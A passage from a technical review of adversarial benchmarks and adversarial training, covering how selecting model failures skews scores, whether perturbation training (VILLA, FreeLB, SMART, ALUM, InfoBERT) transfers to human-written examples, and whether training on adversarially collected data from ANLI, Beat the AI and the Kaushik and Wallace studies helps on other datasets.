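Selection also affects how overconfident models appear on the exam. Phan and colleagues asked each model how confident it was and found calibration errors, a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, of 73 to 89%, which they interpret as a sign that models make things up. Selection can produce such errors even in a well-calibrated model. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the questions about which it is 80% confident. If researchers keep only the questions it got wrong, it will still be 80%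 confident, but its accuracy will be zero. This applies fully only to the models used as filters, and a good model should notice that the questions are unusually hard. Wrong answers in the key can also increase the measured error. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions fell from 63% to 28% after correction.

### What selection leaves out

Bowman and Dahl also argue that selecting for difficulty can remove whole skills from a test. If the selecting model handles negation well, few items about negation will remain, and a later model that gets negation wrong may score as well as one that gets it right. This may be why comparison questions became rare in *Beat the AI* when BERT replaced BiDAF in the loop. AdVQA shows the opposite effect. Questions about numbers are far more common there than in VQA v2, so a model that improved only at counting could gain a lot on AdVQA but little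 on ordinary questions.

Bowman and Dahl argue that a benchmark should cover the full range of skills a task requires, so that a higher score is strong evidence of a better model. They therefore conclude that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. They agree with the designers of adversarial datasets that ordinary benchmarks are too easy and full of shortcuts, but would fix this by improving how researchers collect and check the data.

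This remedy is expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting an improvement from 80% to 81% takes a few thousand items, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Writing 500,000 examples and having ten people label each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour, even with optimistic assumptions about speed.

Hard items are more efficient for comparing two models because an item that both get right doesn't help determine which is better. Removing only such items would lose no information about the difference between the models. But a filter based on a third model also removes some items on which the two disagree, and these may be the items on which the better model has its advantage.

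One way to reduce the bias is to select examples with several different models. Nie and colleagues, who used only copies of RoBERTa in their later rounds, suggest using a more varied set of models. Phang and colleagues propose the same for filtering, though they note that it would take more resources and would not fix low agreement among annotators.

Using several models to select items could increase the share of wrong labels if every model has to fail before an item enters the set. If two models are each 92% accurate, and the pool has two possible answers per item and 3% wrong labels, selecting with one model gives a set with 26% wrong labels. Requiring both to fail raises this to 40% if half of each model's errors are shared with the other, and to 80% if their errors are independent. Picking one model at random for each attempt, as Nie and colleagues did with their copies of a model, avoids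 this increase.

Researchers can also build separate test sets with different models in the loop, as in *Beat the AI*, and then compare two models on a set that neither helped to select. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the selecting model's score. These practices make comparisons fairer, but each set still lacks the items that its selecting model found easy.

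Adversarial scores are easier to interpret alongside scores on ordinary data. RoBERTa scores 22.1% on ANLI's third round, compared with BERT's 28.8%, but its lead of about four points on MultiNLI shows that it is the better model on ordinary text. Human scores on the same items also help. AdvScore, a measure proposed by Sung and colleagues, is based on the difference between human and model performance.

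Bowman and Dahl suggest using ordinary benchmarks for frequent testing and holding occasional adversarial competitions. In these, people would try to fool each of several models, and each model would be scored by how hard it was to find valid failures. Every model would face questions written against it, so none would gain an advantage just because its mistakes differed from those of a single model used to select the questions. But the competitions would take a lot of human work. Unaided writers in *Models in the Loop* needed 81 minutes per validated error, and at that rate, finding 300 such errors for each of ten models would take around 4,000 hours.

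## Whether resistance to perturbations carries over to human-written examples

To find out whether resistance to perturbations carries over to human-written examples, researchers have to test the same models on both. The best comparison is between two models that differ only in whether they were trained with perturbations. Such pairs exist for visual question answering, language inference and image classification, but the models date from 2021 or earlier and are small by today's standards.

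### VILLA and UNITER

VILLA is the UNITER network with perturbation training added. UNITER represents a photograph by features of the regions an object detector finds in it, and a question by word embeddings. In *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained VILLA on small, damaging changes to these features and embeddings, altering the image or the text but never both at once. They did this during both general pre-training and fine-tuning for each task.

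Sheng and colleagues tested two sizes of each model on AdVQA, the questions that people wrote to fool a visual model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| UNITER, base | 71.87 | 25.16 |
| VILLA, base | 70.94 | 25.14 |
| UNITER, large | 73.57 | 26.94 |
| VILLA, large | 72.29 | 25.79 |

They conclude that VILLA may resist machine-generated attacks better but seems to resist human-written ones less well. They also doubt that a lack of perturbation training explains why models do badly on AdVQA.

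The table doesn't show that VILLA is especially weak against human-written questions. The base models score about the same on AdVQA. The large VILLA scores 1.15 points below the large UNITER on AdVQA, but it is also 1.28 points below on ordinary questions. All four models score close to the 27.39% achieved by a rule that gives the most common answer for each question type. A real difference in resistance could easily go unnoticed at scores this low.

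The comparison between VILLA and UNITER is also hard to interpret. Gan and colleagues found that VILLA improved on UNITER on ordinary questions, raising the large model's score from 74.02% to 74.87%, whereas Sheng and colleagues found that UNITER did better. Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned the released pre-trained models themselves. If they fine-tuned VILLA in the ordinary way, without perturbations, they tested only half of the method. They also didn't attack either model with perturbations, so their comparison doesn't establish that VILLA was more resistant. Gan and colleagues designed VILLA to improve ordinary performance rather than resistance. They used perturbations as regularisation, a change to training that keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely.

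In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, Li, Gan and Liu (2020) compared the same two models on nine other tests of visual question answering. None of these used a model in the loop, but they show which kinds of change VILLA handles better. The table gives results for five of them. The second row counts answers that changed when they should not have, so lower is better. The other rows give accuracy.

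| What the test changes | UNITER, base | VILLA, base | UNITER, large | VILLA, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | 64.56 | 65.35 | 67.64 | 68.16 |
| Photograph, with an irrelevant object removed | 8.47 | 7.07 | 8.20 | 6.70 |
| Yes/no questions, joined or negated by rule | 50.00 | 56.17 | 55.95 | 58.29 |
| Answer frequencies, in GQA-OOD | 53.43 | 54.11 | 53.65 | 55.26 |
| Answer frequencies, in VQA-CP v2 | 46.93 | 46.39 | 50.98 | 49.10 |

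VILLA did better in 15 of 18 comparisons across two model sizes and nine tests. The only test on which it did worse at both sizes was VQA-CP v2, where the common answers to a type of question differ between training and test. Li, Gan and Liu suggest that VILLA's local perturbations regularise the model too weakly for this test. AdVQA has a similar shift. About half of its distinct answers never occur in the VQA v2 training data, and small changes to familiar examples can't teach a model those answers.

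Li, Gan and Liu also trained the base UNITER with random noise on the image features, and again with noise from a small network trained to fool it. Random noise gave 0.61 of the 0.86 points gained on reworded questions, but only 0.02 of the 0.95 points gained on edited photographs. Much of the gain on reworded questions therefore looks like ordinary regularisation, while the gain on edited photographs depended on noise designed to fool the model.

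### Reported gains on Adversarial NLI

In language inference, several papers report that perturbation training does help on human-written examples. They use four methods, all of which work with embeddings instead of real words:

- FreeLB attacks the embeddings in several steps and trains the model on the result of each step.
- SMART penalises the model if a small change to the embeddings changes its output. It also limits how far each update can move the model.
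- ALUM applies a similar penalty during pre-training.
- InfoBERT limits how much information the model keeps about individual words. It also ties the model's summary of a sentence to words that an attack identifies as neither fragile nor useless. It can run with or without FreeLB.

*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest gain, stating that ALUM raised RoBERTa's score on ANLI by 7.3 points, from 49.7% to 57.0%. But the 49.7% covers only test items by writers reserved for the test set, while the 57.0% covers the whole test set. Nie and colleagues give RoBERTa 53.7% on the whole set, which reduces the gain to 3.3 points.

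Even 53.7% may be too low. RoBERTa's scores on the three rounds, weighted by the number of test items, average

$$\frac{1000 \times 73.8 + 1000 \times 48.9 + 1200 \times 44.4}{3200} \approx 55.0.$$

The same calculation reproduces the published totals for the ten other models in that table, so either the 53.7% or one of RoBERTa's scores on the individual rounds is probably a misprint. The next table therefore shows the gains over both baselines. Its last column uses ANLI's development set, where RoBERTa scored 55.5%. The scores come from *InfoBERT*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who ran FreeLB and InfoBERT themselves and took the SMART and ALUM results from the original papers.

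| Method, applied to RoBERTa | Test score | Gain over 53.7% | Gain over 55.0% | Gain on development set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 56.2% | 2.5 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| ALUM | 57.0% | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| SMART | 57.1% | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| InfoBERT without FreeLB | 57.3% | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 58.3% | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

A gap of two points on 3,200 items could be due to chance. All five methods gained on the test set, but they share a RoBERTa baseline, so one unlucky training run of that baseline would make all five look better than they are.

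### Robustness or regularisation

Even if the gains are real, they may have little to do with resisting attacks. InfoBERT without FreeLB uses an attack to choose words but never trains on perturbed inputs, and it did at least as well as the three methods that perturb embeddings during training.

These methods also help on ordinary tasks. *FreeLB* (2019) reports that the overall score on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for a small BERT model and from 88.5 to 88.8 for large RoBERTa. To check whether ALUM's gains came merely from longer training, Liu and colleagues trained another BERT model for about the same time without perturbations. ALUM beat it by 2.3 points on ANLI, but also on ordinary tasks, by 1.2 points of F1 on SQuAD and about one point on MultiNLI.

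*SMART* (2019) gives a more direct breakdown, though only for ordinary tasks and a small BERT model. On RTE, an inference task with just 2,500 training examples, the full method raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. Without the perturbation penalty, the model reached 70.8%, so limiting updates, another way to prevent overfitting, was enough for nearly all of the gain. On the much larger MultiNLI, the gain was 1.1 points with the penalty and only 0.3 without it, so perturbations helped more there.

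The ANLI scores so far come from models trained on ANLI's own training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues also trained models only on SNLI and MultiNLI, then tested them on ANLI and on sentences altered by TextFooler, the word-replacement attack. For language, this is the closest available comparison of the two kinds of test.

| Test set | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, unaltered | 92.6% | 93.4% |
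| SNLI, altered to fool RoBERTa | 19.4% | 41.2% |
| SNLI, altered to fool BERT | 56.6% | 60.4% |
| ANLI round 1, written against BERT | 49.2% | 48.1% |
| ANLI round 2, written against RoBERTa | 27.6% | 30.4% |
| ANLI round 3, written against RoBERTa | 24.8% | 26.3% |

The 22-point gain in the second row is partly a selection effect. TextFooler searched for word changes that fooled an ordinary RoBERTa, and any model that makes different mistakes will resist some of those changes. The third row is a fairer comparison because neither model was the target, and FreeLB gained only 3.8 points there. When Wang, Wang and colleagues applied FreeLB to BERT and tested it on sentences altered to fool RoBERTa, the gain on SNLI was 5.6 points. FreeLB still seems to give some general protection against word replacement.

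There is no clear sign that FreeLB training protects RoBERTa on ANLI. Its gains are in rounds 2 and 3, where RoBERTa scores below the 33% expected from guessing, with or without FreeLB. A model can move up towards 33% simply by sharing fewer of the errors that the writers exploited. Round 1 avoids this problem because its writers were trying to fool BERT, and in that round the FreeLB model did slightly worse than ordinary RoBERTa.

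Results on AddSent's distracting sentences were more encouraging. When RoBERTa was trained only on ordinary SQuAD questions, FreeLB raised its F1 under AddSent from 72.9 to 76.3 and its ordinary F1 by just 0.3. This suggests that perturbing embeddings can help against a change as large as an added sentence. However, AddSent builds that sentence by rule from the question, and InfoBERT reached 78.5 without FreeLB.

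A better experiment would be a small version of the competition that Bowman and Dahl propose, in which the same people try to write examples that fool RoBERTa and examples that fool its perturbation-trained version.

### Word swaps and human writing in one benchmark

AdvGLUE combines both kinds of test. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks: sentiment analysis, duplicate question detection and three forms of inference. The test set has 4,978 items. About half contain altered words or typing errors, and a third contain restructured sentences or distractions, such as a random web address or the phrase "and true is true" repeated several times.

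The remaining 747 items are labeled "human-crafted", but only the 193 from ANLI were written by people trying to fool a model. The label also covers AddSent's distractors and items that CheckList and StressTest generated from human-designed templates and rules.

The researchers filtered the word-level and restructured items in three steps:

1. A program kept an altered text only if it fooled three systems: BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models.
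2. The program then removed texts in which more than 15% of the words had changed. For restructured sentences, it kept those most similar to the original by an automatic score.
3. Five people labelled each remaining text. It stayed in the benchmark if at least four agreed and their label matched the original.

This removed about 90% of the successful attacks. The automatic steps removed most of them, typically 600 to 800 of every 1,000 successful attacks, although the paper's abstract attributes the whole 90% to texts that changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Among the texts that reached people, roughly 30 to 40% failed to get four matching votes, and another 20 to 30% got a different label from the original. On MultiNLI, only 2.5% of TextFooler's successful attacks survived the entire process, compared with about 13% for TextBugger, which mostly introduces typing errors.

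The table shows accuracy by item type for models trained on ordinary GLUE data. The word-level column is the unweighted average of five kinds of attack.

| Model | GLUE, unaltered | Word-level attacks | Distractions | ANLI items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 39.8 | 24.2 | 13.5 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 26.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 56.0 | 41.9 | 16.6 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.6 | 62.0 | 40.1 | 15.5 |
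| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.3 | 52.3 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.1 | 55.4 | 31.5 | 14.5 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 67.2 | 47.2 | 22.8 |

SMART raised RoBERTa's word-level score by six points but barely changed its ANLI score, which went from 32 correct answers to 30. FreeLB lowered the word-level score by almost four points but raised the number of correct ANLI answers to 56. The two scores should rise together if perturbation training gives one general kind of robustness. Across all ten models in the paper, the correlation between them is about 0.37, but with only ten models, that can't be distinguished from no correlation.

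FreeLB's ANLI result is hard to attribute to better inference, though. The same model scored only 28 to 32% on AdvGLUE's two MultiNLI sets, which include the ANLI items, while ordinary RoBERTa scored 40 to 51%. ELECTRA also scored high on ANLI but very poorly on those sets. No model reached 33% on the ANLI items, so the higher scores may again come from making different mistakes from the models used to build ANLI.

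### Photographs from outside the training collection

For images, Taori and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, of 204 ImageNet classifiers. The people who chose, took or drew the pictures were mostly not trying to fool a model, so the comparison tests whether resistance to perturbations carries over to natural distribution shift.

Their main measure is effective robustness, a model's accuracy on shifted images minus what its ordinary accuracy predicts. They made the prediction by fitting a straight line, on a rescaled axis, to 78 models with no special robustness training. A model can beat this prediction simply because its ordinary accuracy has fallen, so they added a second measure, relative robustness:

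$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $f'$ is the version with the robustness method, and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted images. Suppose a classifier scores 76% on ordinary photographs and 64% on shifted ones, and after perturbation training it scores 64% and 58%. If standard models that score 64% on ordinary photographs usually score 51% on shifted ones, the new model's effective robustness is +7 points (58 − 51), but its relative robustness is −6 points (58 − 64). The new model loses less accuracy when the photographs change, but the original is still the better choice because it is more accurate on both sets.

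Taori and colleagues found this pattern on video. They scored each classifier on the frame it handled worst in each set of neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to a person. On the two video collections, perturbation-trained models averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness, but the perturbation-trained versions of ResNet-50 averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points of relative robustness. The positive effective robustness makes sense, since neighbouring frames differ by small changes, much like the inputs in a norm ball.

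Perturbation training helped little with new collections of photographs such as ImageNetV2, for which researchers repeated the original procedure for collecting ImageNet's test images. Among models with robustness training or extra data, resistance to pixel attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it barely predicted how well a model would handle the new photographs.

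ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, was one large exception. One perturbation-trained model, which also had a modified architecture, gained 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of relative robustness on it, so it was more accurate there than its ordinary counterpart. Perturbation training can thus help with some changes far outside the norm ball. Training on much more data helped on more kinds of shift, though not consistently, and its best effective robustness on ImageNet-R was 29.1 points.

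Effective robustness is a poor measure on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that researchers kept because ResNet-50 misclassified them. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance, while above that level each extra point of ordinary accuracy adds at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Perturbation training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, as Bunzel also found when comparing newer models. This can leave a model in the range where the test barely detects differences, a problem AdVQA also had with VILLA.

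### The two tests side by side

The table compares a norm-bounded attack with a human-adversarial dataset. Looser perturbation tests, such as TextFooler and AddSent, fall in between.

| | Norm-bounded attack | Human-adversarial dataset |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | An existing input, by no more than a fixed amount | Anything the task allows, including the question, the photograph and the correct answer |
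| Who searches | An algorithm, usually guided by the model's gradients | People, by trial and error against a model or by selecting from a pool |
| What a pass guarantees | With a certificate, no error within the budget, sometimes only with high probability; without one, only that the attacks tried found none | Correct answers on the items tested, with no guarantee for other inputs |
| What a failure shows | The model is unstable near that input, provided the label is still correct | The model gets an input wrong that people can answer, provided the label is correct |
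| How a good score can mislead | The attack was too weak, or the budget excludes the changes that matter in use | The model makes different mistakes from the model in the loop, or has trained on similar items |
| How a bad score can mislead | The change altered the correct label | The test kept only this model's failures, or checkers missed wrong labels |

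## Whether training on adversarially collected data helps elsewhere

Training on adversarially collected data usually helps a model on other adversarial sets, but results are mixed on ordinary data for the same task and on datasets that other teams collected. People who try to fool a model write examples on which its shortcuts fail, so researchers hoped that training on these examples would force a model to learn something more general. But the model might learn only to handle similar examples, or get worse at the easy questions that the writers had no reason to ask.

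### Inference models trained on ANLI

Nie and colleagues added the three rounds of ANLI training data to BERT's ordinary training data one at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| BERT's training data | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI, first set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| With round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
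| With rounds 1–2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| With rounds 1–3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |

BERT's score on each round rose most when it trained on data from that round, and little of the improvement carried over to later rounds. After training on rounds 1 and 2, BERT scored 33.4% on round 3, about the same as guessing, though round 3 also introduced new kinds of text.

The extra data did little harm to ordinary accuracy. BERT lost about one point on MultiNLI, while RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI with or without ANLI and gained 0.2 points on the first MultiNLI set. Nie and colleagues also replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with the same number of ANLI examples. They conclude that this improved its scores on SNLI and MultiNLI too, but no score changed by more than half a point, and some fell.

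RoBERTa's results when trained on ANLI alone are better evidence that the model learns something general from the data. With about 163,000 examples, it scored 86.3% on the first MultiNLI set, compared with 90.8% when trained on 943,000 examples from SNLI and MultiNLI. On SNLI's photo captions, it scored 83.5%, nine points below its usual score. But no control group wrote hypotheses for the same passages without a model to fool, so ordinary examples about those passages might have transferred just as well.

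Nie and colleagues also used the hard items from SNLI and a set of stress tests that Naik and colleagues published in 2018, each of which targets one known weakness. The table compares RoBERTa with and without ANLI in its training data. Where the table gives two figures, they are for the versions of the test based on MultiNLI's two sets.

| Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, hard items | 84.5 | 84.7 |
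| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Antonyms | 81.6, 77.2 | 85.9, 82.1 |
| Negation | 61.9, 61.9 | 62.2, 61.9 |
| Word overlap | 67.9, 66.2 | 67.4, 65.6 |
| Length | 88.0, 88.5 | 88.4, 88.5 |
| Spelling errors | 86.2, 86.5 | 86.3, 86.7 |

The large 18.5-point gain in numerical reasoning makes sense because many of the hypotheses that fooled the models in ANLI's first two rounds relied on numbers. RoBERTa also improved by four to five points on antonyms. Nie and colleagues write that ANLI seems to help with negation and word overlap as well, but RoBERTa's scores on those tests barely changed. Training on ANLI therefore gave RoBERTa some skills that carried over to other tests, but did not make it more robust in every respect.

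### Question answering and the strength of the opponent

The three *Beat the AI* datasets allow a more controlled test because Bartolo and colleagues could compare them with ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. They trained models on 10,000 questions of each kind and averaged the results over ten training runs. The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa.

| Training questions | Ordinary SQuAD | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
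|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Training on questions written against BiDAF, the weakest model, lowered RoBERTa's score on ordinary SQuAD by only 2.8 points and raised its scores on the adversarial sets by over 17 points. BERT's SQuAD score fell by 2.1 points. When the questions were written against the two stronger models, the SQuAD losses grew to 7.7 and 10.7 points for RoBERTa, and to 7.0 and 11.0 points for BERT.

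The last two columns show scores on outside datasets. Natural Questions consists of real search queries, collected without a model in the loop. Training on the questions written against BiDAF instead of SQuAD raised BERT's score on Natural Questions from 68.2 to 69.8, but training on the questions written against RoBERTa lowered it to 62.4. The large gains on DROP, a dataset of questions that often need counting or comparison, are weaker evidence of general ability because DROP's question writers also had BiDAF in the loop.

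Bartolo and colleagues suggest that questions written against a stronger model differ more from ordinary ones. They also consider that BERT and RoBERTa may not be able to learn much from questions designed to beat such models. BiDAF lost more than 30 points on SQuAD when trained on any of the three adversarial sets, and it scored 11.6 on new questions from the set written against it. Wrong answers may also contribute, since human checkers rejected more of the test questions written against stronger models, and the training questions were not checked this way.

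Mixing in ordinary questions removed the loss on SQuAD. When Bartolo and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial questions to SQuAD's full training set of 87,599, RoBERTa scored 86.5 to 86.7 on SQuAD, compared with 86.3 without them. On the questions written against RoBERTa, its score rose from 26.7 to between 42.4 and 45.9. In this mix, training questions written against the strongest model helped most on all three adversarial tests.

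This mixed data also helps models ignore distracting sentences, although the people who wrote its questions could not change the passages. *Models in the Loop*, by Bartolo and colleagues, reports that adding all three sets to SQuAD raised BERT's F1 under AddSent from 73.7 to 80.1. About half of that gain may reflect generally better question answering, since BERT's score on unaltered SQuAD rose by three points. RoBERTa and ELECTRA gained only about one point each under AddSent.

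### A randomised comparison

These experiments compare datasets that different people wrote at different times, so the writers' skill or instructions may explain some of the results. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed this problem by assigning writers at random. Of the 984 workers in their study, 741 wrote questions. One group tried to fool BERT, a second tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model to fool.

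All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage. Writers who were trying to fool a model received another $0.15 for each success, so they could double their pay. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

Kaushik and colleagues then built three matched training sets. For each passage, the first set included the questions that fooled BERT. The second included the same number of questions, chosen at random from all five that the BERT group wrote about the passage. The third included the same number, chosen at random from those written about the passage by the group that wrote normally. The three sets thus covered the same passages in the same proportions, with about 11,300 questions each. Doing the same with the ELECTRA group's questions gave three sets of about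 14,600 each.

They trained BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa ten times on each set. The tests included the three *Beat the AI* sets and twelve outside datasets covering subjects such as biomedicine, news, film plots, trivia and school textbooks. The table shows results for training data from the BERT group and its matched controls. Each figure is an unweighted average of the published exact-match scores.

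| Model trained | *Beat the AI*: fooled BERT | *Beat the AI*: random from same writers | *Beat the AI*: written normally | Outside: fooled BERT | Outside: random from same writers | Outside: written normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| ELECTRA | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| RoBERTa | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

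Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BERT, instead of normally written questions, raised its exact-match score from 12.8 to 21.9 on the *Beat the AI* set written against RoBERTa, from 20.0 to 30.2 on the BERT set and from 40.0 to 46.3 on the BiDAF set. BERT and ELECTRA gained little or nothing on average. Adversarial training data can therefore fail to help even on adversarial test sets, where it usually helps most.

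On the outside datasets, all three models did better on average when trained on normal questions than on adversarial ones. For BERT, the advantage was statistically significant on nine of the twelve datasets and exceeded ten points on six of those nine.

DROP was an exception. RoBERTa scored 24.4 on it after training on normal questions, 34.1 after training on questions that had fooled BERT and 38.1 after training on the random adversarial ones. Without DROP, the average advantage of training RoBERTa on normal rather than random adversarial questions would double, from 1.3 to 2.6 points. DROP's question writers also worked against a model, so it resembles the *Beat the AI* sets more than the other outside datasets do. Numerical questions may also help explain the exception. In samples of 100, they made up 11 of the questions that fooled BERT and 18 of the random ones from the same writers,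 but only 7 of the normal ones.

However, the ELECTRA group wrote no more numerical questions than its controls, and training on a random sample of its questions still gave RoBERTa an advantage of about seven points on DROP. BERT gained nothing on DROP from adversarial data, so neither explanation is complete.

Mixing did not fully solve the problem in this study. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the outside datasets when trained on 23,100 questions from a version of Natural Questions. Adding normally written questions raised the average to 47.7 and adding random adversarial ones raised it to 47.0, but adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2. Mixing may have worked better in *Beat the AI* because adversarial questions made up only about a tenth of the data there, whereas the questions that had fooled BERT made up a third of the mixed data here.

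### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

All three models scored higher on the outside datasets, by 4.6 to 6.8 points on average, when they were trained on a random selection of the adversarial questions rather than only on those that had fooled a model. Training on the random selection even made BERT slightly better at answering new questions that had fooled it. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

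One likely reason is that the questions that fool a model cover a narrower range. Among 1,130 development questions from each source, 148 of the normal ones began with "when", compared with 103 in the random adversarial set and only 50 among those that fooled BERT. If BERT was good at finding dates, question writers had little reason to ask for them, and a model trained only on the questions that fooled BERT would have few date questions to learn from.

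Errors in the answer key could be another reason, because they tend to be concentrated among the questions a model appears to get wrong. In this study, checkers reviewed only about a fifth of the questions. The researchers discarded all the work of writers who made many errors, but occasional mistakes would have remained.

Nie and colleagues found the opposite when they trained on equal numbers of ANLI examples. Verified errors, which are hypotheses that the model mislabelled and whose correct labels other people confirmed, were much more useful than unchecked hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly, especially in later rounds. But Nie and colleagues measured usefulness on ANLI's own development sets, which contain only verified errors. Wrong labels would also have been less of a problem because the errors had been checked.

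*Models in the Loop* provides more evidence that trying to fool a model matters, but its results on outside data contradict those of Kaushik and colleagues. Bartolo and colleagues also assigned writers at random and had them write questions about passages from the same pool. They collected 2,000 questions from people trying to fool a strong ELECTRA model and 2,000 from people working without a model. They then trained an ELECTRA model on each set and tested both on the same twelve outside datasets.

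Training on the adversarial questions gave higher F1 on all twelve datasets, with an average of 58.8 compared with 52.0. F1 rose by 20.1 points on SearchQA and 15.3 on DROP, but by less than one point on HotpotQA and SQuAD. When the researchers added 2,000 ordinary SQuAD questions to each training set, the adversarial data still gave a higher F1, 60.1 compared with 56.1.

Only 1.86% of these adversarial questions had validly fooled the model, so successful attacks can hardly explain the advantage. Results from settings where an assistant helped the writers also support this conclusion. The setting with 9.46% validated errors scored only 55.2 on the outside datasets. Across all 16 settings in which writers tried to fool a model, the validated error rate and the outside score correlated at about −0.59. This does not prove that questions that fool the model make training worse, because the assistants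 also changed how people wrote.

Several differences could explain why the two randomised studies disagree. Kaushik and colleagues used over five times as many training questions, and Bartolo and colleagues note that adversarial data tends to help more when there is little of it. A more varied set may help a lot when there are only 2,000 examples, but with 11,000, even writers who aren't trying to fool a model may cover most common kinds of question. The model was also much harder to fool in *Models in the Loop*, so that study's data consisted almost entirely of failed attempts. In that respect, it resembled Kaushik and colleagues' random adversarial set more than their set of questions that had fooled BERT.

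Chance may also have played a part. *Models in the Loop* does not report how much scores varied between training runs. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, ELECTRA's scores on a single outside dataset often had a standard deviation of two to five points.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Supporters of adversarial collection could object that one round is too short a test. Retraining the model after each round should force writers to look for new weaknesses, so that the dataset gradually covers more of the task. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested this by collecting language inference data over 20 rounds. To make that many rounds feasible, the study used only ten paragraphs, from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday.

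The researchers compared three groups of writers. One worked without a model, one faced the same RoBERTa model throughout, and one faced a RoBERTa model that was retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, and other workers checked the labels. To reduce disagreement, the researchers used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

For the final test, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, with no model in the loop. They aimed for a wide range of difficult inferences. Because they did not select items that a model got wrong, the test avoids the selection effects that distort scores on ANLI. The researchers then removed items on which too few workers chose the correct label, which left 979.

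Normal data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but progress soon levelled off and adversarial data overtook it. After 20 rounds, a model trained on data that people had written against the updated model scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than a model trained on normal data, which implies a score of about 79% for the latter. A model trained on data written against the fixed model scored between the two. People scored 93.2%, so a clear gap remained even with about 700 examples per paragraph.

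Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each as normal ones, but Wallace and colleagues judge that a few of them were still better value than many normal ones. Adversarial data helped less with ALBERT, a different model that no writer had tried to fool. Its accuracy was 83.1% with normal data and 85.8% with data written against the updated RoBERTa, or about 16% fewer errors.

Writers facing the updated model wrote longer and more varied hypotheses. In round 20, a writer working without a model wrote that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A writer facing the updated model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", and checking that claim requires counting relatives instead of finding a name.

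Wallace and colleagues also report fewer shortcuts in the adversarial data. A model that saw only the hypotheses scored 75.4% on the normal data and 69.7% on the data written against the updated model. Part of this difference arises because the labels are less balanced in the normal data, where always choosing the more common label would score about 58.5%, compared with 54.6% on the adversarial data. The hypothesis-only model beat these baselines by roughly 17 and 15 points, so the clues in the adversarial hypotheses were only slightly weaker.

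Wallace and colleagues tested the three final models on MultiNLI and on HANS, a test for models that assume entailment whenever a hypothesis reuses the premise's words. All three did about as well as the original RoBERTa, which had not trained on any of the new data. The HANS result is especially disappointing because the adversarial data had relatively few examples in which heavy word overlap coincided with entailment.

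### Rounds, coverage and shared passages

The results of Kaushik and Wallace and their colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Kaushik's single round of question writing corresponds to the start of Wallace's 20-round study, when normal data was also better. Early adversarial examples include many unusual cases but few of each kind, so they may teach a model less than the same number of plainer examples. After several thousand examples about ten paragraphs, normal writers were adding little new, while people facing an updated model still had a reason to look for something different.

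The studies also differ greatly in how densely they cover each passage.

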